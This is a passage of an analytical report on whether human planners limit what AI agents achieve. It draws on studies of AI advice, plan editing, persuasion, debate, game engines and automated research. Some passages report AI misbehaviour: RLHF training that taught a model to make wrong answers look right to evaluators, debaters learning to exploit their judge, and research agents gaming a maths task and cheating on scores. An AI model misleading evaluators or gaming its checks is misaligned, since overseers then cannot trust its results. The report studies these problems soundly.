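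Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys. The adviser's average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial did 8 to 10 percent worse with the adviser, while the others did about 15 percent better. The evidence for that gain was weaker, and its interval included zero, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

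In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the split to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation. Neither the questions nor the advice seemed to differ enough to matter, and the split appeared to come from which suggestions the owners chose to implement. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, names the owner's judgment as the key factor.

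If the second explanation is right, this would be excellent evidence that a planner's judgment limits what she gets from advice. The researchers randomly assigned the adviser, but they could only infer afterwards, from chat logs and surveys, why it helped some owners and hurt others. They have already changed their explanation once. Better-performing owners may also have had more money or staff to carry out a suggestion properly. Two months is also a short time for a business, since an owner who spends on a new product in the first month may look worse in the second even if the idea was good.

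Still, the trial is evidence that asking for advice can leave a planner worse off, even though she is free to ignore it. Five suggestions will help the lead if she judges them well, but otherwise she may abandon something that worked.

### Editing an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), people worked directly on plans written by an AI system. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card, booking flights and changing an alarm, and then carried them out in a simulation. About half of the 248 participants could edit the plans first, and about half, chosen separately, could correct the agent while it worked.

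Three of the plans were flawless and three had faults. Editing helped with one of the faulty plans, for a currency exchange, in which the agent had combined two transactions into one step and so carried out only one of them. Edits raised this plan's success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But editing made all three flawless plans worse on average, and the average quality over all six tasks fell from 3.8 out of five to between 3.6 and 3.7.

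He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted each plan to produce the right result. Averaged over the tasks, 87 percent of those who could not edit the plans trusted the faulty ones, the same share as trusted the flawless ones. Their trust was sometimes reasonable, because the agent usually paid off the credit card despite a faulty plan. But at least 80 percent also trusted the currency plan, which failed every time.

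*Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses the related difficulty of overseeing an AI system that people know is usually but not always right. After three good plans, the lead has some reason to check the fourth less carefully, even though a flawed plan could look just like the others.

*Plan-Then-Execute* used online workers, an agent that was weak by today's standards, and tasks that all came with explicit instructions. Participants checked whether a plan would do what the instructions asked, so the study didn't test whether they could spot a wrong subgoal. But this makes the result more worrying, since checking a plan against written instructions should be easier than spotting a wrong subgoal.

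### Approval without accuracy

None of these proposals came from a system trained to win its particular judge's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested what such training can do. Human evaluators with relevant expertise judged the answers that a model gave to reading questions and programming problems before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings.

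After the model's training, the evaluators made more mistakes, and their approval of the answers rose more than the answers' accuracy did. For a fair comparison, the study measured how often people approved wrong answers using only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. The trained model became better at making wrong answers look right, without being asked to.

These evaluators judged answers that the researchers could check automatically. A five-year plan for the clinics has no answer key, so training on the lead's approval could go further wrong before anyone noticed. The model is old, but rewarding any model based on ratings creates the same incentive, as OpenAI found with the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

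An adviser can also be told to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's mind about a UK policy or raise money for a charity. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

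Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight more hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the charity experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

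The AI seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People barely noticed inaccuracy, since the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

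As a simple precaution, the lead could therefore ask every adviser for the same short proposal, say 300 words, and refuse to read more until she has picked the points she wants to check. She may miss some useful detail, but a plan supported by forty reasons is hard to check, and people apparently believe such plans quite easily.

However, these people gave opinions and small donations, mostly within a quarter of an hour, while the lead can take a week and look at her own data. There was also no correct choice, so the experiments can't show that persuasion led to worse decisions. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but by then the lead would already have built the reminders.

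### What debate adds

The best way to counter a persuasive adviser may be to add a second adviser who argues the opposite. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most about 100 words.

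The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, who argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The comparison favors debate because its judges started below 50 percent. If the arguments had only confused them into guessing at random, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points. The people with a single adviser started at about 50 percent, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would reach 57.6 percent or more about one time in eleven. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

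An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern. Debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3 percent. The evidence favours hearing both sides over hearing one, but it is less clear that debate is always better than letting people answer by themselves.

In the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate worked well when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. When debaters lacked this advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A 2026 study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right.

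Debate is therefore more useful to the lead when the agents have information she lacks. Two agents that have read the old booking module know something she doesn't, and an argument between them would probably bring up the waiting list. But neither agent has extra information about whether patients will still like reminders in a year, so debate would help her much less with that question.

Using an AI system as the judge would save the lead's time, but it was less reliable. In one setting that Carro and colleagues tried, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of four games in which one AI system oversees another. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability between the two systems, but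 every method worked less well as the overseen system got stronger.

Researchers have also begun training models through debate, which might address the problem with RLHF. According to the same review, one 2026 study improved models' mathematical reasoning this way, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI system's ratings.

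In all the experiments with human judges, people decided which answer was right. None had to choose a plan and wait to see how it turned out.

### A trial that would settle the matter

To find out whether AI proposals raise the limit on human planning, somebody would have to let planners choose and then carry out more than their favourites. Suppose a trial recruits managers of businesses with the same aim, such as clinics that want fewer missed appointments. Each manager writes a plan of her own, reads ten AI proposals and rates all eleven. Only then does the trial randomly decide which kind of plan her clinic will follow:

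- her own plan
- one of the ten proposals, picked at random
- the proposal she rated highest
- the proposal she prefers after two AI critics have argued about the list
- the proposal that the AI system itself ranks first.

Identical coding agents carry out every plan. Six months later, people who don't know each clinic's group count the missed appointments.

If managers do better with their chosen proposal than with their own plan, the strong form of the ceiling is wrong for this kind of work. The difference between the chosen and the random proposals measures what the managers' judgment adds to the list, without assuming a bell curve. The critics' group shows whether argument improves the choice. The last group tests the sceptics' view. If the AI's first choice does at least as well as the managers' choice, their approval isn't improving the plan, and the only reasons to keep it are safety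 and their right to decide.

Half of the lists should come from a system trained on managers' approval and half from one trained on results. If managers choose well from the second system's lists but not from the first's, the problem is the training rather than the managers.

The trial would need to be large. In Kenya, two groups of 320 businesses gave a margin of error of about 0.11 standard deviations, enough to detect a real difference of roughly 0.16. Five groups of that size would total 1,600 businesses, and even that might be too few. If good and bad plans typically differ in their effects by a fifth of a standard deviation of business performance, a manager with an r of 0.5 gains only 0.15 standard deviations by choosing among ten plans, slightly less than groups of that size can detect.

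Large websites could run a cheaper version. Coding agents could build all eleven of a planner's options, and the site could show each one to a random share of its visitors, so that every rating could be compared with a result. Two hundred planners would produce 2,200 such comparisons, whereas Si and colleagues could afford to have only 43 ideas carried out. But this works only for plans that show their value within weeks, and the lead has the least need to judge those in advance.

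## What capable systems find that human planners miss

Requiring a planner's approval has a downside only if she would refuse some good plans. Board games are the best place to look for plans that experts would refuse, because the result of the game shows whether a strange move worked even if nobody understood it.

### A move that looked like a mistake

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo with one neural network that selects moves and another that predicts the winner. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, according to Google DeepMind (2026), the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

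The commentators could compare AlphaGo's move only with what good players normally do, because nobody can calculate a hundred moves ahead. An overseer who had to approve each move would probably have refused this one. Experts called it brilliant after the game, but they could do so only because AlphaGo had been free to play it.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the move was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The rules determine who has won, so a program that gets better at winning is doing what its designers wanted, however odd its moves look. Losing a game also does no harm.

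In most other work, a strange plan may score well because the system has found something new, or because the score is wrong in a situation that nobody had in mind. Suppose the unexplained double-booking pattern reduces missed appointments at the clinics. It may be using the slots better, or the longer waits may be causing the least reliable patients to stop booking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same danger in AI safety research, where results could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

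### Teaching people what the machine has learned

If people could learn the ideas behind such moves, they would approve plans they used to refuse, which would raise the ceiling on what the AI systems they direct can achieve. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for *concepts*, meaning patterns of internal activity that go with a particular kind of plan. They kept the concepts that another AI system could learn from examples and that contained something missing from human games.

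Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, one from 0 to 42 percent and another only from 38 to 44. Together they got about 13 of 52 puzzles right before studying the solutions and 24 after.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to that square. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king so much that White can safely give up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster missed this but called it clever after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. The lead would react similarly to the waiting list.

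The lesson on another concept, valuing space over winning back a pawn, didn't work. One grandmaster solved a puzzle on it before the lesson and failed one afterwards. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

All four players had the lesson, so we can't tell how much they would have improved through practice alone. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers had picked concepts that seemed teachable, so the scores are weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

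There is much more data on Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

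Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the change, the first move that made a game different from all earlier ones scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards it scored only 0.09 points lower, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60.

The professionals seem to have learned something general, as the grandmasters may have done, since memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of their improvement. About 60 percent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 percent of games are unique by move 21.

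The study is observational, so other changes in those years may have contributed, and an AI program graded the moves. The estimates also control for who was playing, so they would miss any improvement during the flat period that came from stronger players replacing weaker ones. Still, they suggest that individual professionals, who had strong reasons to improve and learned the result of every game, didn't get much better over their careers until they had machines to learn from. Human planners can apparently stay near the same level for a very long time even while they keep learning.

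### Strong engines with weak partners

A very good plan may work much less well if someone weaker has to continue it. Chess players often copy a move that an engine recommends and then find that they can't follow it up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this with two engines in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, plays at a superhuman level. Maia imitates human players, and the version they mostly used imitates people at about the 20th percentile on a popular chess website.

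In one kind of chess game, each side had a strong and a weak engine, and a coin toss before every move decided which of them played it. In the other, called "hand and brain", the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chose a move with it. The researchers built three engines adapted to a partner like Maia, and all three beat Leela at both games when both sides had Maia as the weak engine. The highest scores, counting a draw as half a win, were 66.5 percent in the coin-toss game and 60 percent at hand and brain.

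Neither winner was a better chess player than Leela. In ordinary games against Leela, the coin-toss winner scored 14 percent and the hand-and-brain winner 0.5 percent. In the coin-toss games, the winner's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, lowering its side's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lowered that chance by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

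Part of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, which would not help in work without an opponent, such as running a dental clinic. A version that only tried to help its partner scored 57 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for one that only set traps. The adaptation was also quite specific to Maia. The winner's score fell to 44 percent when its partner was a different weak engine of about the same strength as Maia.

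These results suggest that the loss from human planning is somewhat smaller than it looks, because a plan is worth less in practice when the people carrying it out can't manage it. If receptionists have to run the double-booking pattern and deal with whatever goes wrong, a simpler schedule that they understand may work better, even if the pattern is better in theory. This does little to reduce the loss where AI workers carry out the whole plan.

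Hand and brain chess also shows that dividing the work can waste much of the stronger player's skill. Leela beats Maia almost every time in ordinary chess, but when Leela could only name the piece to move and a second Maia chose the move, the pair scored just 60 percent against Maia playing alone.

But Hamade and colleagues always had the stronger engine direct the weaker one, the reverse of a human planner with capable workers. An experiment closer to this report's question would have Maia name the piece and Leela choose the move. The pair's score against Leela alone would show how much a weak planner weakens a strong worker's play. In a second version, Leela could suggest three pieces and Maia could pick one. If that pair did much better than the first, it would suggest that a weak player can recognise good plans it wouldn't have made. These experiments would need no new engines, though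 naming a piece is a much narrower instruction than most subgoals.

### Automated researchers and human ideas

Research on AI systems falls between games and clinics, because experiments produce a score within hours but the score only approximates what the researchers want. In two projects, Anthropic and its collaborators had Claude agents propose and test ideas for making other models safer.

In the earlier paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

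The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. A planner who had to approve each direction would presumably have turned some of these down, so this is fairly direct evidence that requiring approval loses value. But when the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production-scale model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. On a maths task, the agents also found a shortcut that human planners would have missed and would not have wanted. They noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, which let them score well without doing what the task was meant to test.

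*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the later project, included a larger comparison with humans. Agents worked on ten faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. They wrote training methods, tested them on benchmarks and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults from 28 people, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

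Anthropic warns against reading this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, and a researcher might have fixed that with a second attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, while people supplied about four ideas per fault. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average.

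In the deception results, the size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on the comparison. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' methods closed 20 percent on average. But Anthropic also says the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

The agents won mainly by trying many variations on ideas that people already had, so most of their winning ideas were not like Move 37 either. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A human planner could have approved nearly all of these variations but would not have had time to think of them.

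Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could test a method only if another model judged it novel enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Unusual ideas can therefore be valuable, but a good training score is weaker evidence for them than a win in Go.

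### Whether human direction helps or hinders

The same project compared thirty runs that began with a human idea with thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups ended with similar scores. Agents given a human idea had to try it first but could drop it if something else clearly worked better, much like a learner that has a programmer's options and can also take any step of its own. The result suggests that a person's starting point adds little for these agents, but it doesn't show how they would score if they had to keep to it.

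Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments, workflows prescribed by people often constrained the agents unnecessarily and made their results worse, though they give no figures for this. But giving each of the nine agents a different research direction made progress much faster and raised the final score. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave five agents different human ideas. Their agents used a newer model and shared a survey of the literature, and either could explain the difference. Without the survey, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29 percent, though each figure comes from a single run. So agents that did well without human direction may still have relied heavily on what people had written.

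For the lead, this suggests giving several agents different parts of the problem and letting them choose their methods. One could study why patients forget, another why they can't cancel, and a third how to fill empty slots. She would plan the search, and her own favourite idea would matter less.

### Measuring the loss outside games

Chen and colleagues' records could give a first estimate of how much is lost when people must approve an AI system's methods. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, without any results. Experienced researchers could read a sample of the 1,601 papers and mark which methods they would have approved. Since the agents tested the methods anyway, the scores of the rejected ones would show what the researchers would have missed.

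A fair comparison would use equal numbers of approved and rejected methods, because a larger group is more likely to contain one that scores well by luck. It would also use tests that the agents had never seen. The researchers found cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' attempts, mostly by re-running the same method in the hope of a higher score. Planners should get credit for refusing methods that win by cheating.

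An estimate from old records would probably understate the loss, because agents built on each other's work. An approved method might exist only because an earlier method that people would have rejected had succeeded. New runs could correct for this by comparing three groups of agents. The first would test whatever they liked, the second would test only methods that a researcher had approved, and the third would have to follow a researcher's own idea throughout. The gap between the first two groups would measure how much is lost by requiring approval, and the gap between the last two would show how much people gain by choosing from proposals instead of writing the plan.

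The lead could try the double-booking pattern at four randomly chosen clinics for three months. Besides missed appointments, she would need to track kept appointments, waiting times and patients who leave, because missed appointments could also fall if the pattern drove people away. She would also have to accept a plan she can't explain, which is easier at four clinics than at all of them.

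## Where planning is the bottleneck and where execution is

How much a company loses by keeping people as its planners depends on the work. Work is *execution-bound* if carrying out the given subgoals better would improve results most, and *planning-bound* if choosing better subgoals would. If the dental clinics already know what they need and the software company can't build it fast enough, the work is execution-bound, and better judgment from the team lead would change very little. A planner can hold work back by being slow or by choosing badly, and these problems have different remedies.

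### When planning takes too long

Suppose planning takes 20 percent of a project's time. By the formula behind Gwern's argument about speed, making execution ten times faster makes the whole project

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times faster, while the limit is still five.

By the same formula, planning becomes the bigger obstacle once it takes longer than execution, which here happens when execution is more than four times faster. Before the agents arrive, doubling the speed of execution makes the project 1.67 times faster, while halving the planning time makes it only 1.11 times faster. Once execution is ten times faster, doubling its speed again raises the overall speedup from 3.6 to 4.2, while halving the planning time would raise it to 5.6.

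This limit applies to how long one project takes. The company could still finish more projects a year by hiring a second lead, or by having the first one plan the next project while her agents build the current one. Neither would help if she kept choosing the wrong things to build.

### When planners choose badly

Drug discovery is a good example of a field where the bottleneck is choosing what to pursue. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing them against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the industry's research cost per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010.

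In their model, each candidate drug has a score on some test, perhaps in cells or mice, and a true quality, such as how well it would work in patients. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is the test's *predictive validity*, which plays the same role as r in the earlier model of choosing among plans. The company pursues only candidates that score above a threshold, and it can set a higher threshold if it screens more candidates.

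If one candidate in 100 is good enough to succeed, the model gives these success rates among the candidates the company pursues:

| Predictive validity | Pursuing the top 1 in 1,000 | Pursuing the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

Raising the validity from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as screening ten times as many candidates. With a validity of 0.2, the company would have to screen several hundred times as many to gain as much as it would by raising the validity to 0.3. Scannell and Bosley think many people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 in validity too small to notice, while everyone would notice a tenfold rise in screening.

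Screening more candidates helps most when the test is already good, so it makes sense to improve the test first, and adding more mediocre tests is a poor substitute. Suppose a tenth of all candidates are good enough and a tenth pass each test. A single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one success for every 14 candidates screened. Two tests with a validity of 0.7 require 33 candidates per success, and three with a validity of 0.6 require 70. A second test can even make the choice worse if its results mostly match the first test's but predict the outcome poorly. This could happen if the lead adds an AI critic that makes the same mistakes about patients as her adviser.

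The model shows that poor tests *could* cancel out huge gains in screening, but not that they did. Scannell and Bosley hypothesise that the best tests became redundant once they had led to good treatments, which left researchers with diseases that have worse tests. Companies never directly measure most of the correlations involved. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites some consistent evidence, a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials in people. But researchers may also drop a promising treatment for lack of money.

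### How to tell which limit applies

The earlier formula for how long a company waits for a plan that works, (B + T)/q, gives a rough rule. B and T are the times spent building and testing a plan, and q is its chance of success. Perfect planning would raise q to 1 and divide the wait by 1/q. Instant execution would reduce B to zero and divide the wait by 1 + B/T. Planning therefore offers the larger possible gain when

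1/q > 1 + B/T.

In the earlier examples, a third of plans work and each takes 20 days to execute. At the clinics, where a test takes 80 days, perfect planning would cut the wait by two-thirds, while instant execution would cut it by only a fifth. For the large website, where a test takes ten days, either change alone would cut the wait by two-thirds.

Planning is more of a bottleneck when results are slow to arrive, because building faster doesn't shorten the test. It is also more of a bottleneck when only a few of many plausible subgoals are good, since q is then low. How much is at stake depends on the time and money a failed attempt would waste and the harm it would do. The rule applies only if the company can recognise success. If it can't, trying more plans doesn't help, because nobody knows which one to keep, and the outcome depends entirely on the planner's judgment.

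Here is how some kinds of work compare:

| Work | Time until results | Can people check success? | Cost of a failed attempt | Plausible subgoals | Probable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Often hours or days | Yes | Very low | Many, but easy to try | Execution |
| Writing software to a clear specification | Minutes | Mostly, with tests | Low | Few | Execution |
| Building software to change what customers do | Weeks or months | Yes, with enough customers | Moderate | Many | Planning |
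| Discovering a drug | Years | Yes, in clinical trials | Very high | Very many | Planning |
| Setting corporate strategy | Years | Rarely | Very high | Many | Probably planning |

The first row is limited by execution only because someone has already chosen the theorem. Proving it still requires choosing intermediate results, but an AI worker can try hundreds of them and discard the failures. A mathematician who insisted on picking each one herself would slow the search and might rule out the route that works. Deciding which theorems are worth proving is harder to do by trial and error, because it can take decades to learn whether a theorem was useful, and people may never agree.

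Software appears in two rows because its bottleneck depends on what the company counts as success. The bottleneck is execution if the goal is to send appointment reminders on time, but planning if the goal is to reduce missed appointments. Drug discovery also includes tasks limited by execution, such as making a molecule that chemists have already chosen.

Corporate strategy is the area where it is least certain whether planning or execution is the bottleneck. A company tries one strategy at a time in a market that keeps changing, so it rarely finds out what another would have achieved.

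### What faster coding has done for software

Much of the evidence on software comes from counting *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that other people can review before accepting. He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) studied a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their accepted pull requests within a year. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

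The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this increase may have had causes other than AI. An estimate that compares developers only with colleagues in the same month is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46.

Reviewing didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

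Other evidence also suggests that people either spend more effort reviewing AI code or skip the review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review, though He and colleagues found no such difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI received no explicit review before people closed them.

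Reviewers mostly check whether a change works and fits the rest of the program, and seldom whether anyone needs it, so this evidence doesn't prove that human planning limits the results. If checking is the bottleneck, AI could relieve it and leave the planning to people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, so the rest would still have needed some other check.

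He and his colleagues also tested whether developers had merely split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. They found that pull requests had become larger, and that developers produced more features and bug fixes. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. But the researchers didn't measure what the new code achieved, so we can't tell whether the extra features were worth building.

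Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further towards finished products. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting AI autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
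|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Recorded changes to the code (commits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

They explain the shrinking effect with a model in which every stage combines output from the stage before it with human effort. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is very low. If both matter equally at the start, the output of a stage is

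(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the material coming in and H is the human effort, both set to 1 before AI. Raising X to 2.8 increases output by only 24 percent, and unlimited X would increase it by 26 percent. With X at 2.8, doubling the human effort would bring output to about 2.3 times the original level.

If this model is right, human effort is therefore a serious constraint. But H includes reviewing, testing and preparing a release as well as deciding what to build, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the constraint is planning. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, though Demirer and colleagues matched them with others who had been similarly active.

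The most suggestive evidence comes from app stores. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of the apps failed to attract even a modest audience. We would expect this if developers were using their new speed to build things few people wanted. But the apps may instead be badly made, or customers may need more time to find them. Good apps also compete for the same limited hours of attention. The data leave out most software that companies write for themselves, where a useful program may have only a dozen users.

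### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research they hand to AI, but they have an interest in how fast they appear to be progressing.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human effort in mid-August. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

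OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work and found that high-level planning remained a minimal share. This is consistent with people doing the planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning. An agent might write a thousand lines of code to carry out a one-sentence decision, so planning could be a small share of the text even if agents made every important choice.

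Anthropic uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The person who writes the prompt has usually chosen the task, so an agent that builds the whole reminder service alone could count as leading the work even if the human lead was wrong to want reminders. At AL5, the AI would also find the problem and decide what to do about it, but Anthropic said none of the work it measured had reached that level.

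Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at planning too. In an Anthropic test summarised by gentic.news, people and models chose the next step in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the person's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The result could depend heavily on which sessions Anthropic picked, and choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study.

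The same summary reports a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, whose median estimate was that a newer model had raised their output about fourfold. We should be careful with such answers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like this.

An independent test separates planning from execution more clearly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agents wrote.

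The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems they met, which most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected. But the original authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents came up with plausible subgoals, similar to the ideas the authors had started with, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

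These are largely failures of planning, and a researcher who checked the work after five hours might have prevented some of them. The agents in the previous section did better at choosing their own directions, but they had benchmarks that scored each attempt. This fits the rule above, since a quick and fairly reliable score lets an agent recover from a bad choice.

Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the tests with a different model and different software, and they plan to try newer models.

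### Whether better workers make planning matter more

As agents get faster, B falls and we can gain less by speeding up execution further. More work then becomes planning-bound. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, though it says computing power may also limit progress.

However, faster agents also make mistakes cheaper. When they cut building time from 20 days to two in the earlier examples, perfect planning has fewer days of waiting left to save:

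| | Before | After | Days perfect planning would save before | Days it would save after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large website, 10-day test | 90 days | 36 days | 60 | 24 |
| Clinics, 80-day test | 300 days | 246 days | 200 | 164 |

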